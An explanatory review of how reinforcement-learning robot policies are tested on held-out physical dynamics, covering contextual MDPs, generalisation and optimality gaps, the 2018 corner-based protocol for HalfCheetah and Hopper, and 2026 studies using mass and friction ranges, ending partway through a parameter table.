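# Testing reinforcement-learning policies on held-out dynamics: continuous parameter ranges and discrete variants

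## Background: training and testing under different dynamics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the program receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Training changes the program to maximize the total reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy.

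Researchers usually train robot policies in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage. For a long time they also scored the policies there, on the same robot they had used for training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this habit with supervised learning, where separate test data are standard. A policy can do well on its training robot and still fail when the robot is somewhat heavier or the floor more slippery. To test for this, the designer trains the policy under some physical conditions and evaluates it on held-out dynamics, which are conditions that training never included.

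### A hopping robot with an adjustable mass

The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, a software library that contains many of the field's standard simulated robots. One of the simplest is Hopper, a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, whose task is to hop forward. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page gives the details. Every 0.008 seconds the policy receives 11 values (the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities) and outputs three torques, one for each hinge. The reward for a step is

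$$r_t = 1 + v_t - 0.001\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2$$

where $v_t$ is the forward speed in metres per second and $a_t$ is the vector of torques, each between −1 and 1. The constant 1 is a bonus for staying upright. An episode lasts 1000 steps, or eight seconds, but it ends early if the torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Gymnasium lists a return of 3800 as the threshold for this task, which works out at about 2.8 metres per second for eight seconds without a fall.

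A robot's dynamics are its transition function $T(s'|s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the robot is in state $s$ and the policy outputs action $a$. Multiplying the mass of every body part by a factor $c$ changes this function. At $c = 2$, the same torque produces less acceleration, so the same state and action lead to a different next state. None of the 11 observations contains the mass, so a heavy Hopper and a light one in the same state give the policy identical inputs and differ only in how they move next.

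The underlying simulator is MuJoCo, short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact", a general-purpose physics engine. Google DeepMind's *Overview* states that the company acquired it in October 2021 and open-sourced it in May 2022. A user describes the robot in a readable text file, so changing a mass or removing a motor is a small edit. MuJoCo stores this description, which normally stays constant during a run, separately from the positions and velocities, which change at every step.

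Four other Gymnasium robots recur in the experiments. The Farama Foundation describes them on its pages *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant* and *Swimmer*.

| Robot | Body | Torques | Observations | Upright bonus, and early end after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, moves in a vertical plane | 3 | 11 | yes |
| Walker2d | two legs, moves in a vertical plane | 6 | 17 | yes |
| HalfCheetah | front and back leg, moves in a vertical plane | 6 | 17 | no |
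| Ant | four legs, moves in three dimensions | 8 | 105 | yes |
| Swimmer | chain of three links in a fluid | 2 | 8 | no |

The last column affects how to interpret test scores. A Hopper that falls at step 100 gets no reward for the other 900 steps. A HalfCheetah continues to step 1000 even if its gait is poor, and it can score below zero because moving backwards earns negative reward.

Dynamics can also change by accident. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, but in version 5 both feet have 1.9. Anyone who trains a policy in version 4 and runs it in version 5 is therefore testing it on unseen dynamics, perhaps without noticing.

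### Contexts, and the return on each side of a split

The usual formal model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward function, a transition function and a distribution over starting states. It describes a single robot with a single set of dynamics. Kirk and colleagues therefore work with a contextual Markov decision process, which describes a whole family:

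$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s'|c), p(c))$$

Here $S'$, $A$ and $O$ are the states, actions and observations, $R$ is the reward function and $T$ is the transition function. The new term is $C$, the set of contexts. A context $c$ is a number, vector or label that fixes the dynamics for one episode (in the general formalism it may also change the reward, the starting states or the observations). The function $\phi$ determines what the policy observes, including whether it observes $c$. The last two terms are the distribution of starting states in each context and the distribution of contexts. The context never changes within an episode. For the Hopper, $c$ is the mass scale, and fixing $c = 2$ gives an ordinary Markov decision process, $\mathcal{M}_2$.

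A test on held-out dynamics needs two subsets of $C$, a training set $C_{train}$ and a test set $C_{test}$. Restricting the family to a subset $C'$ changes nothing except the context distribution, which becomes zero outside $C'$ and grows in proportion inside it so that it still sums to one. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ on the subset is the average over its contexts:

$$\mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C'}) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\right]$$

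Training may use only $C_{train}$, and the goal is to maximise the return on the test set, $J(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{test}})$. This objective is called zero-shot because the policy gets no further training in the test contexts. Kirk and colleagues let the two sets overlap, but Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, require them to be disjoint, as they are in a strictly held-out dynamics split.

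Write $J_{train}(\pi)$ for the expected return of the same policy on the training set. The generalisation gap is the training return minus the test return:

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = J_{train}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

If a Hopper policy averages 3000 on the training masses and 1800 on the test masses, the gap is 1200. A smaller gap is often better, but Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero. A policy that only balances on the spot has a similar problem. It collects the upright bonus 1000 times, and the torque penalty subtracts at most 3 points over the whole episode, so its return is about 1000 at every mass at which the motors can hold the body up. Its gap across those masses is practically zero, even though the robot never moves forward.

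The generalisation gap can also make a policy look worse than it is. A very heavy Hopper may be unable to hop fast under any policy, in which case part of the gap reflects the robot's weight rather than the policy. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) therefore measure the optimality gap, which is the best achievable return in each context minus the return the policy obtains there, averaged over the contexts. The best achievable return is unknown for most robots, so they substitute the return of a specialist policy trained only in that context. If specialists reached 3800 at every mass, the balancing policy would have an optimality gap of about 2800 and a generalisation gap of zero. However, a badly trained specialist makes the general policy look better than it is.

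### Ranges, variants and combinations

Designers hold out dynamics for testing in two ways. In a continuous parameter split, the context is a number and the test set is a region of its range. For example, a designer can train the Hopper at mass scales from 0.5 to 2 and test it at scales from 2.1 to 3. Discrete variants are separately constructed configurations. HalfCheetah has six motorised joints, so disabling one at a time yields six damaged robots, and a designer can train on five and test on the sixth.

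Mass scales have an order and a distance, so 2.1 is closer to 2 than 3 is, but a dead front shin and a dead back foot have no such relation. This difference between the two designs affects almost everything a test can establish. Kirk and colleagues call factors with an order "ordinal" and unordered sets of choices "cardinal", and every continuous parameter is in effect ordinal.

Interpolation means testing inside the region of parameter values that training covered, and extrapolation means testing outside it. If the training masses are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the standard mass, a test at 1.1 is interpolation and a test at 1.5 is extrapolation. Neither term has an obvious meaning when the change is a single disabled joint, because joints don't lie on a numerical scale, and disabling any joint that was always intact in training creates a new condition.

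With two or more parameters, a test can also use a held-out combination of values. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, either friction varies from 0.5 to 1 during training while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses two values that each occurred in training, but never in the same episode. A test with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation, whatever the gravity. Discrete variants can also be combined, for example by training with either the front foot or the back foot disabled and testing with both disabled.

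Kirk and colleagues rank interpolation along an ordinal factor as probably the easiest kind of generalization, followed by unseen combinations that involve a cardinal factor, then extrapolation along an ordinal factor, and finally extrapolation to an entirely new cardinal value. They argue from what training makes available, and the order may well be different for a particular robot.

Benjamins and colleagues tried several of these tests on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. They varied the pole's length and the time between control updates, and compared three shapes of training region: a full rectangle, one where the two parameters varied together only a little, and one where only one parameter varied at a time. Policies did fairly well inside the full rectangle and some way beyond it. No policy reliably handled held-out combinations, whether or not it received the context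 as an input. Contrary to what the researchers expected, policies that received the context handled more of the long update intervals after training on the narrowest region.

Distance in parameter values is also an imperfect guide to distance in dynamics. When the same researchers varied pole length together with gravity, policies without context information did much better, and the researchers suspect that the two effects cancel. This is plausible because a simple pendulum's period depends on the ratio of length to gravity. Doubling both leaves the period unchanged, so a context outside the training range on both parameters can be nearly equivalent to a training context.

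### One behaviour for all dynamics, or behaviour that adapts

A robust policy uses one behaviour that works tolerably under all the dynamics it encounters. For example, a Hopper with a slow, low hop might stay upright at any mass from 0.5 to 3. An adaptive policy changes its behaviour with the dynamics, for example by pushing harder when the body is heavy, so it needs some information about the context.

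Benjamins and colleagues use a three-state example to show the limits of robustness. From the same starting state, the same action leads to a state worth 10 in one context and a state worth 1 in another. A policy whose only input is the current state must act identically in both. More generally, if no single policy is optimal in two contexts, the best action differs between them in at least one state. They conclude that a policy optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if the context is among its inputs.

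The theorem is about optimality, so a robust policy may still lose very little. The conflict may also never arise if different dynamics carry the robot into different states. Benjamins and colleagues did find a loss on CartPole, where they compared one policy trained on 64 pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75 with a specialist for each length. The specialists mostly solved the task, while the general policy scored at least 30 points lower on average and completed around 40% fewer episodes.

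The standard way to produce either type of policy is domain randomisation, which means training one policy on many randomly drawn contexts. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) applied it to a robot arm that pushes a puck. They randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each link and the friction of the puck, and maximised the return averaged over the draws. Most of the parameters stayed fixed for a whole episode, as the definition of a context requires, but the control delay and the sensor noise varied from step to step.

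The learning algorithm is chosen separately from the randomisation that varies the training dynamics. A common choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between running the policy to collect data and making several rounds of updates on those data. It removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction (20%, say) from its value under the policy that collected the data. PPO has no component that deals with contexts. Schulman and colleagues tested it on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, among others, and scored each run on its last 100 training episodes, following the older practice of testing a policy on the robot it was trained on.

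Whether the policy can adapt depends on its inputs. The simplest method is to append the context, such as the mass scale, to the observation. That works in a simulator, but the true value is rarely available on a real machine. A recurrent policy has an internal memory that summarises earlier states and actions, so it can in principle infer the dynamics from how the robot has responded so far. Peng and colleagues trained a recurrent policy for their arm only in simulation and ran it on the real arm without further training. However, in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020), recurrent policies for the two-legged robot Cassie transferred consistently to the hardware only after training with randomised dynamics. Without that randomisation, memory makes it easier for the policy to exploit quirks of one simulated robot.

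A context encoder is a separate component that infers the dynamics. As Ndir and colleagues describe it, the encoder compresses a list of recent transitions (each a state, an action and the next state) into a short vector, which the policy receives along with the current state. Researchers more commonly train the encoder first to help predict the next state, then freeze it and train the policy. Ndir and colleagues instead train both together so that the vector captures what the policy needs. In their experiment with an Ant whose torso mass varied, this joint method accumulated the most reward over training, with an area under the reward curve of 62,282 averaged over ten runs. Policies with no context information reached 57,552. Policies that received the true mass scored −20,673, which is strange because they were supposed to be the upper bound. These figures come from the training contexts,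 so they measure how well and how fast the policies learned, not how well they generalise to new masses.

Recurrent policies and encoders are both compatible with a zero-shot test, because they adapt within the episode while their trained weights stay fixed. But they need to observe some transitions before they can adapt. At the first step of a test episode, the encoder of Ndir and colleagues has no transitions, so the policy receives a vector of zeros. A Hopper that topples after half a second has produced about 60 transitions. If that is too few to infer its mass, an adaptive policy must first keep it upright with behaviour that is robust to different masses.

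## A central range for training and its corners for testing: HalfCheetah and Hopper, 2018

Until 2018, researchers studying generalisation in reinforcement learning each chose their own tasks, parameter ranges and scores, which made their methods hard to compare. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a common protocol that trains a policy inside a central box of parameter values, then tests it in the corners outside that box. They ran it on six simulated tasks: four classic control tasks, including CartPole, and two rob
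tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

Both robots came from Roboschool, a now-deprecated OpenAI package with its own versions of the MuJoCo robots. Roboschool's reward also penalizes electricity use and collisions, so its returns are not comparable with those from MuJoCo.

### Default, random and extreme robots

Three parameters vary in each robot: power, which multiplies the force of every motor; the density of the torso; and the sliding friction of the joints. The default version of a robot keeps all three at their usual values. The random version draws new values at the start of every episode, uniformly and independently, from an interval around each default. The extreme version draws each value from two intervals, one below the random interval and one above it.

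| Parameter | Robot | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| power | HalfCheetah | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 |
| power | Hopper | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| density | both | 1000 | 750–1250 | 500–750 or 1250–1500 |
| friction | both | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

The default version follows the older practice of training and testing on one fixed robot. The random version represents conditions in which an engineer could realistically collect training data, and the extreme version represents edge cases that appear only in deployment. Packer and colleagues picked the intervals by hand so that a policy trained on the default robot would struggle on random robots and fail on extreme ones. A steep drop in that policy's performance therefore partly reflects the choice of intervals, and comparing several methods on the same intervals is more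 informative.

### The three quarters of the box that no episode samples

The extreme version draws power, density and friction all from outer intervals, so each robot is extreme in all three at once. For HalfCheetah, the random version draws from exactly the middle half of each full range, and the extreme version draws from the two outer quarters. Cutting each range into quarters divides the parameter space into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equal blocks. The random version covers the 8 blocks in the centre, the extreme version covers the 8 at the corners, and neither covers the other 48.

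| Parameters outside the random interval | Blocks | Share of the box | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 12.5% | random |
| one | 24 | 37.5% | never sampled |
| two | 24 | 37.5% | never sampled |
| all three | 8 | 12.5% | extreme |

Hopper's random power interval is narrower, 0.30 wide instead of 0.40, so the centre fills 10.7% of the box and the corners 14.3%, which again leaves 75% unsampled. This unsampled share grows with the number of parameters. If the central interval covers half of every range, as in HalfCheetah, the share for $d$ parameters is $1 - 2 \cdot (1/2)^d$, which is 50% for two parameters and 99.8% for ten.

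This gap includes a robot with weak motors but an ordinary torso and joints, and one whose only fault is stiff joints. The protocol includes neither, though they are arguably the first cases an engineer would want to test. A poor score on the extreme version also can't be traced to one parameter, since all three changed together.

The corners are also not always where the dynamics differ most. A HalfCheetah with power 0.6 and torso density 625 lies in a test corner if its friction is also extreme. Its motors have 67% of their default strength and its torso has 62.5% of its default density, so the ratio of strength to torso weight is within 7% of normal. Changing only the power to 0.6 lowers that ratio by a third, but puts the robot in the unsampled region. The two changes in the corner don't fully cancel, because the legs keep their full weight. Still, half of the eight corners pair weak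 motors with a light torso or strong motors with a heavy one, and these may well change the dynamics less than their position suggests.

Kirk and colleagues use the convex hull of the training contexts, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all, to separate interpolation from extrapolation. The random version's training contexts already fill their hull, so the design cannot test a held-out combination of familiar values. It tests the centre and the far corners of the box but not the region between them.

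### Success rates and the three scores

For both robots, Packer and colleagues scored each test by the percentage of episodes in which the robot walked 20 metres within 1000 steps. They chose a success rate partly because the reward depends on the dynamics. A heavier torso uses more energy, so the Roboschool reward falls even if the robot walks just as well. A success rate also lets researchers compare simulators whose rewards differ in details hidden in the code.

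The success rate ignores speed as long as the robot covers the distance within the time limit. In videos of HalfCheetah policies, Packer and colleagues noticed that training on random or extreme robots tended to produce a forward-leaning gait with short, stiff, twitching strides. This gait was slower than the one learned on the default robot, but it seemed to resist falls better, and some of these policies could recover after the robot landed on its face. Return would penalise the slower gait even if it covered the distance in time.

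Every algorithm trained on each of the three versions and took its test on each of the three, which gives nine pairs. Write DR for the success rate of a policy trained on the default version (D) and tested on the random version (R), and use E for the extreme version. The three published scores are:

- Default: DD
- Interpolation: RR
- Extrapolation: $\sqrt[3]{DR \cdot DE \cdot RE}$

For the interpolation score, training and test robots come from the same parameter ranges, so the split is not strictly held out. The exact values in a test episode are still almost certainly new.

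The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates, so it is zero if any of them is zero. This happened to PPO on Pendulum, one of the four classic tasks. Policies trained on the default pendulum never succeeded, even on that pendulum, and PPO's extrapolation score was 0%. Policies trained on random pendulums reached a 31.8% success rate on other random pendulums, so the zero is weak evidence of what varied training can do.

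A bigger problem with this score is that two of its three factors, DR and DE, come from policies trained on a single body. Only RE measures whether training on a central range prepares a policy for the corners, and Packer and colleagues never report it separately. An extrapolation score of 38.6% could come from a DR of 60%, a DE of 20% and an RE of 48%, or from 90%, 7% and 91%. A policy trained on the random version would fail on about half of the extreme robots in the first case and about a tenth in the second.

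The three scores also leave out EE, the success rate of policies trained and tested on extreme robots. EE would have helped show how many extreme robots can walk 20 metres at all. Without it, a low extrapolation score could mean either a poor policy or a robot too weak for its weight.

### PPO, EPOpt and RL² on the two robots

Packer and colleagues chose two general-purpose algorithms, PPO and A2C, and combined each with EPOpt and with RL², two schemes designed for generalisation. A2C is an actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside a second network that predicts the return. Training lasted 15,000 episodes and each test 1,000, and they repeated everything five times. They tuned settings such as the learning rate by success on the version used for training, so the test corners did not influence the tuning. The table gives mean success rates in percent. Its A2C, PPO and EPOpt policies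 have no memory, while RL² is recurrent.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah: default | interpolation | extrapolation | Hopper: default | interpolation | extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 85.1 | 92.0 | 40.5 | 15.5 | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| PPO | 96.6 | 95.0 | 38.5 | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 99.8 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 80.8 | 21.4 |
| RL² with A2C | 88.0 | 62.5 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
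| RL² with PPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On HalfCheetah, PPO handled the whole random range almost as well as the single default robot, and its score collapsed only on extrapolation. On Hopper, it lost more than half of its success rate even on interpolation, where the test robots came from the range it had trained on. EPOpt, built on the same PPO, succeeded with 80.8% of the random Hoppers, so most of them could be controlled. Most of PPO's shortfall on this range therefore came from failing to learn it in 15,000 episodes.

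*EPOpt* (2016) introduced the first of the two special schemes and tested it on MuJoCo versions of a hopper and a half-cheetah. An ordinary algorithm maximises the average return over all the robots it trains on, so the policy can do badly on a few difficult ones if it does well on the rest. EPOpt maximises the average over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of them. In Packer and colleagues' version, each round of training runs 100 episodes, each with a newly drawn robot. For the first 100 rounds, the policy learns from all the episodes. After that, $\epsilon$ drops to 0.1, and the policy learns only from the ten episodes with the lowest return.

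Combined with PPO, EPOpt raised mean interpolation and extrapolation on both robots. The evidence for the extrapolation gains is weak, though, because both are less than two standard errors. Over five runs, the standard deviation for extrapolation was 9.4 points for EPOpt and 15.1 for PPO on HalfCheetah, and 16.6 and 6.8 on Hopper. EPOpt was also unreliable when trained on the default Hopper. Its mean there was 58.6% with a standard deviation of 47.5, so some runs nearly always succeeded and others nearly always failed. Combined with A2C, EPOpt never succeeded on either robot. It helped PPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Pendulum, the three tasks with continuous actions, but brought no consistent gain on the three with discrete actions. Packer and colleagues concluded that a continuous action space matters for EPOpt's success.

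RL² instead tries to adapt to each robot. Its policy is a recurrent network that receives the current state, the previous action, the previous reward and a marker for the end of an episode. It keeps its memory across a trial of two episodes with the same robot, so it can use the first episode to infer how that robot moves. Packer and colleagues scored only the second episode, so RL² had a full practice episode in each test context. Its weights stayed fixed, but a strict zero-shot test would not allow this practice.

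RL² did poorly even with this advantage. With PPO it learned neither robot, and with A2C it learned HalfCheetah but lost 25 points between the default and random versions. Shortening trials to one episode raised the mean extrapolation score of RL² with A2C over all six tasks from 33.5% to 55.8%, so the longer sequences probably made training harder. Recurrent PPO without the RL² scheme also failed, scoring 20.2% on the default HalfCheetah and 0% on the default Hopper. Where a method failed to learn the standard robot, we can't tell from its results whether adaptation helps on unusual ones.

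### MountainCar: when the extremes are easier

In MountainCar, one of the classic tasks, a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley, usually by rocking back and forth to gain speed. Packer and colleagues counted an episode as a success if the car reached the hilltop within 110 steps. Both PPO and A2C scored higher on extrapolation than on interpolation, which looks impossible. PPO succeeded in 84.1% of interpolation episodes but had an extrapolation score of 90.2%. For A2C, the figures were 84.1% and 89.7%.

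Packer and colleagues suspected that most settings in the extreme version were easy. To check, they took policies trained on the default car and plotted their reward across values of force and mass. Rewards were higher in the extreme regions than in the random one. The largest extreme regions had a strong push, which got the car up the hill in far fewer than 110 steps.

The published ranges explain the result almost completely. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the velocity follows the equation

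$$v_{t+1} = v_t + (a_t - 1)F - G\cos(3x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the car's position, the action $a_t$ is 0, 1 or 2 (push left, do nothing, push right), $F = 0.001$ is the force of the push and $G = 0.0025$ is the strength of gravity. Packer and colleagues list 0.001 and 0.0025 as the defaults for force and mass, so their "mass" appears to be $G$. The default car has a ratio $F/G$ of 0.4, too low to drive straight up the steepest part of the slope.

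In the extreme version, $F$ comes from either 0.0001–0.0005 or 0.005–0.01. The upper interval is 12.5 times as long as the lower one, so a uniform draw lands in it 93% of the time. Extreme values of $G$ never exceed 0.01, so every car with $F$ in the upper interval has a ratio of at least 0.5. About 93% of the extreme cars are therefore stronger relative to the hill than the default car. In the random version, only 84% have a ratio of 0.4 or more.

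If a policy succeeded exactly when the ratio was at least 0.4, whichever version it trained on, its interpolation score would be 84.4%. Its extrapolation score would be 90.0%, the geometric mean of 84.4%, 92.9% and 92.9%. Both numbers are within half a percentage point of what PPO and A2C achieved. The match shows that a policy could produce the odd result without any special ability to extrapolate, though it doesn't prove that 0.4 is the true threshold.

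A region outside the training range is therefore not necessarily harder than the range itself. Mráz and Biedenkapp (*Dynamic Context Scheduling*, 2026) remark that with gravity or force, usually only one extreme is difficult. For their main experiment, they instead varied the length of CartPole's pole, because very short and very long poles both cause failures. They scored the contexts below and above the training range separately. HalfCheetah's extrapolation score instead pools all eight corners, although results for the four with strong motors may differ greatly from those for the four with weak ones.

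### Plain training against specialised methods in later studies

Packer and colleagues' main conclusion, based on averages over six tasks and several combinations of methods, was that ordinary algorithms generalise better than schemes designed to generalise. A2C had the best mean extrapolation score, 63.7%, although it barely learned Hopper. EPOpt with PPO came second with 59.3%, ahead of plain PPO with 48.4%, and had the best mean interpolation score, 85.2%. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, EPOpt with PPO was ahead of both A2C and plain PPO. EPOpt's failure with A2C and the poor training of RL² lowered the specialised schemes' overall results.

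Of the 2018 results, those for recurrent policies depended most on the software used. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, tested a better implementation on the same HalfCheetah and Hopper ranges. They gave the policy and the network that estimates returns separate memories, because a shared memory had made learning unstable, and replaced PPO and A2C with TD3, an algorithm that reuses stored experience many times. Their recurrent policy scored 98.9% on interpolation and 65.6% on extrapolation for HalfCheetah, and 75.7% and 29.9% for Hopper. In 2018, recurrent PPO had scored 21.1% and 7.6% on HalfCheetah, and 0% on Hopper.

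For extrapolation, these figures also exceed EPOpt's 53.4% and 21.4%, which Ni and colleagues copied from the 2018 tables. That comparison is less reliable. They describe extrapolation as training on a small range and testing on a separate one, which fits only RE, yet they also say they followed the original procedure, whose score includes policies trained on the default robot. They also chose their best configuration by its final results on the benchmark, whereas Packer and colleagues had kept the test corners out of their tuning. And because the learning algorithm changed along with the memory, the gain isn't due to memory alone. Shortening the training sequences from 64 steps to 5 raised Hopper's extrapolation score by a factor of 1.4. Even so, recurrent policies clearly failed in 2018 because of how they were implemented. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that policies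 with memory, trained over many dynamics, can generalise well to unseen dynamics within a single task.

Another 2018 finding was that policies trained on varied robots can handle similar robots without any special mechanism. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on MuJoCo itself, with mixed results. For Walker2d they varied mass, friction, gravity and a constant wind. They drew values from a bell curve around the defaults, rather than from separate boxes, and widened the curve for harder tests. PPO policies trained on the default robot had an average return of 3229 at a test width of 0.2 and 2462 at 0.4. Policies trained at a width of 0.2 got 2985 and 2468, so varied training brought no clear benefit, even at the training width. Averaged over five tasks, it did improve generalisation.

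Zhao and colleagues didn't reserve any region of the parameter range for testing, and many of their test robots were close to the default, which gives an advantage to a policy trained on the default robot. Their results therefore don't contradict the HalfCheetah scores, but they show that the benefit of varied training depends on the robot and the range. They also compared seven variants of PPO and found that those with higher training returns tended to generalise worse under changed dynamics, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.48 on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah.

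Plain domain randomisation is still a standard baseline. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) compares its own specialised method with it on four MuJoCo robots, using a newer algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), for the baseline. The effect of the choice of algorithm is less predictable than the 2018 tables suggest. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it, and found that randomisation favours none of them systematically. Wider training ranges cover more dynamics but make learning harder, and the best width depends on both the task and the algorithm, which is consistent with PPO's trouble with the random Hoppers.

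Small changes to plain training can also help. Mráz and Biedenkapp let the context drift or jump within each training episode but kept it fixed in every test. On CartPole, for PPO policies that didn't observe the pole's length, this raised the typical return over contexts inside and outside the training range from 410 to 463. The 463 comes from the best of many schedules, chosen by that same score, so part of the gain may be luck.

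## Ranges and combinations of mass, friction and body shape in studies of 2026

The 2018 corner design changed every parameter at once and left most of the box untested. Five studies from 2026 divide continuous ranges in other ways, differing in how they space the values, how far outside the training range they test, and whether they change one parameter or several. These choices can produce odd results, such as two methods in one study scoring higher on values outside the training range than on new combinations inside it.

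### Mass and friction in equal ratios

Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that learn only from recorded data. The recordings cover many versions of a robot, and the policy must then control versions that training left out. For Hopper and Walker2d, the researchers multiply either the body's mass and inertia or the ground friction by a factor

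$$\sigma = 1.5^{\lambda}$$

and take 40 evenly spaced values of $\lambda$ from −2 to 2. Each value gives one robot.

| Scale factor $\sigma$ | Robots | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66–1.52 | 20 | training |
| 0.44–0.53 and 1.95–2.25 | 10 | test |
| between these regions | 10 | none |

The published edges are approximate, since an even grid would put the fifth-heaviest robot at 1.91 rather than 1.95.

Evenly spaced exponents give a logarithmic scale, on which neighbouring values have a constant ratio. Here each robot is 4.2% heavier than the one before. The scale is symmetric around the standard robot, because the heaviest has 2.25 times the normal mass and the lightest has 1/2.25 of it. If the forty masses were spaced in equal steps over the same range, 12 robots would be lighter than normal and 27 would be heavier. The two lightest would differ by 10% and the two heaviest by 2%.

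It makes sense to express changes in mass as ratios because acceleration is force divided by mass. For a given force, halving the mass doubles the acceleration and doubling the mass halves it, so these changes are equally large, though not necessarily equally difficult for the policy. A linear range from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original mass is uneven because it allows a decrease by a factor of 2 but an increase by a factor of only 1.5.

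The ten unused robots leave a gap on each side of the training range. If a policy does well at 1.52 and badly at 1.95, this split can't show where it starts to fail. The split also doesn't test interpolation, because the scores inside the range come from the 20 training robots.

All the main methods in the study use a context encoder, which gives the policy a code of 20 numbers. Jeong and colleagues argue that a good encoder is not enough, because a robot outside the training range can produce a code unlike any that the policy trained on. Their method, PLATO, creates such codes during training. It takes a code $z$ that lies at distance $d$ from the average code of its batch and moves it further out:

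$$z' = z + \alpha\,\sigma_d\,(d/\bar{d})^2\,\hat{n}$$

Here $\hat{n}$ is the direction away from the average, $\bar{d}$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances in the batch, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. Ten learned models then predict a few steps of motion for the imaginary robot with code $z'$, and the policy trains on both these predictions and real data. Each predicted step has a weight of $1/(1+ku)$, where $u$ measures how much the ten models' predictions differ and $k$ is a constant, so predictions that are probably wrong count less in training.

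At test time the weights stay fixed, but the encoder receives transitions that a specialist recorded on the test robot. A policy that has to work out the dynamics from its own first steps gets less help.

The table gives mean returns and standard deviations over five training runs for PLATO and CSRO, the earlier method whose encoder PLATO reuses. Episodes last 200 steps, so the returns are much lower than in the usual 1000-step tasks.

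| Robot and parameter | CSRO: training range | CSRO: outside | PLATO: training range | PLATO: outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass | 556 ± 31 | 494 ± 59 | 584 ± 12 | 508 ± 26 |
| Hopper, friction | 584 ± 15 | 358 ± 48 | 526 ± 42 | 369 ± 29 |
| Walker2d, mass | 311 ± 52 | 315 ± 66 | 507 ± 53 | 401 ± 54 |
| Walker2d, friction | 386 ± 111 | 361 ± 80 | 682 ± 18 | 649 ± 27 |

PLATO had a higher average outside the range than all five encoder-based baselines in each of the four families. Its lead was large only for Walker2d's friction, where the best baseline, ER-TRL, scored 454 ± 74. For Hopper's friction, PLATO effectively tied with the best baseline, which scored 366 ± 31. MerPO, another earlier method, did slightly better than PLATO on extreme Hopper masses, scoring 516 ± 24, but it trains further on data from each test robot, so its test was not zero-shot.

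On Walker2d, three of the five baselines scored higher on the extreme masses than on the masses they had trained on. FOCAL, for example, rose from 270 ± 44 on the training masses to 340 ± 77 on the extreme ones. The differences are small compared with the spread between runs, so they may be noise. But the test average also pools very light walkers with very heavy ones, and if the light ones are easier, their scores can hide failures at the heavy end, as the strong cars' scores did in MountainCar. Comparing each return with that of a specialist trained on the same robot would help to separate these explanations. Jeong and colleagues already trained these specialists to record the data.

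PLATO's average return fell by 106 points on the extreme Walker2d masses, the largest generalisation gap of the six methods, but it still had the best return there.

### Five body parameters at once

*Graph-Operator World Models for Morphology-Parameter Generalization in Continuous Control* (Yang, Yang and Zhao, 2026) proposes separate tests of interpolation, extrapolation and held-out combinations for versions of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah that differ in several parameters. The tests are for a world model, a learned model that predicts the robot's motion so that a planner can choose its actions. The paper reports no experimental results.

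All values multiply those of the standard robot. The gear of an actuator determines how much torque a motor command produces.

| Quantity | Training | Extrapolation | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| link length | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–0.75 or 1.25–1.40 | 0.85, 0.95, 1.05, 1.15 |
| link mass | 0.75–1.25 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.30–1.50 | 0.85, 0.95, 1.05, 1.15 |
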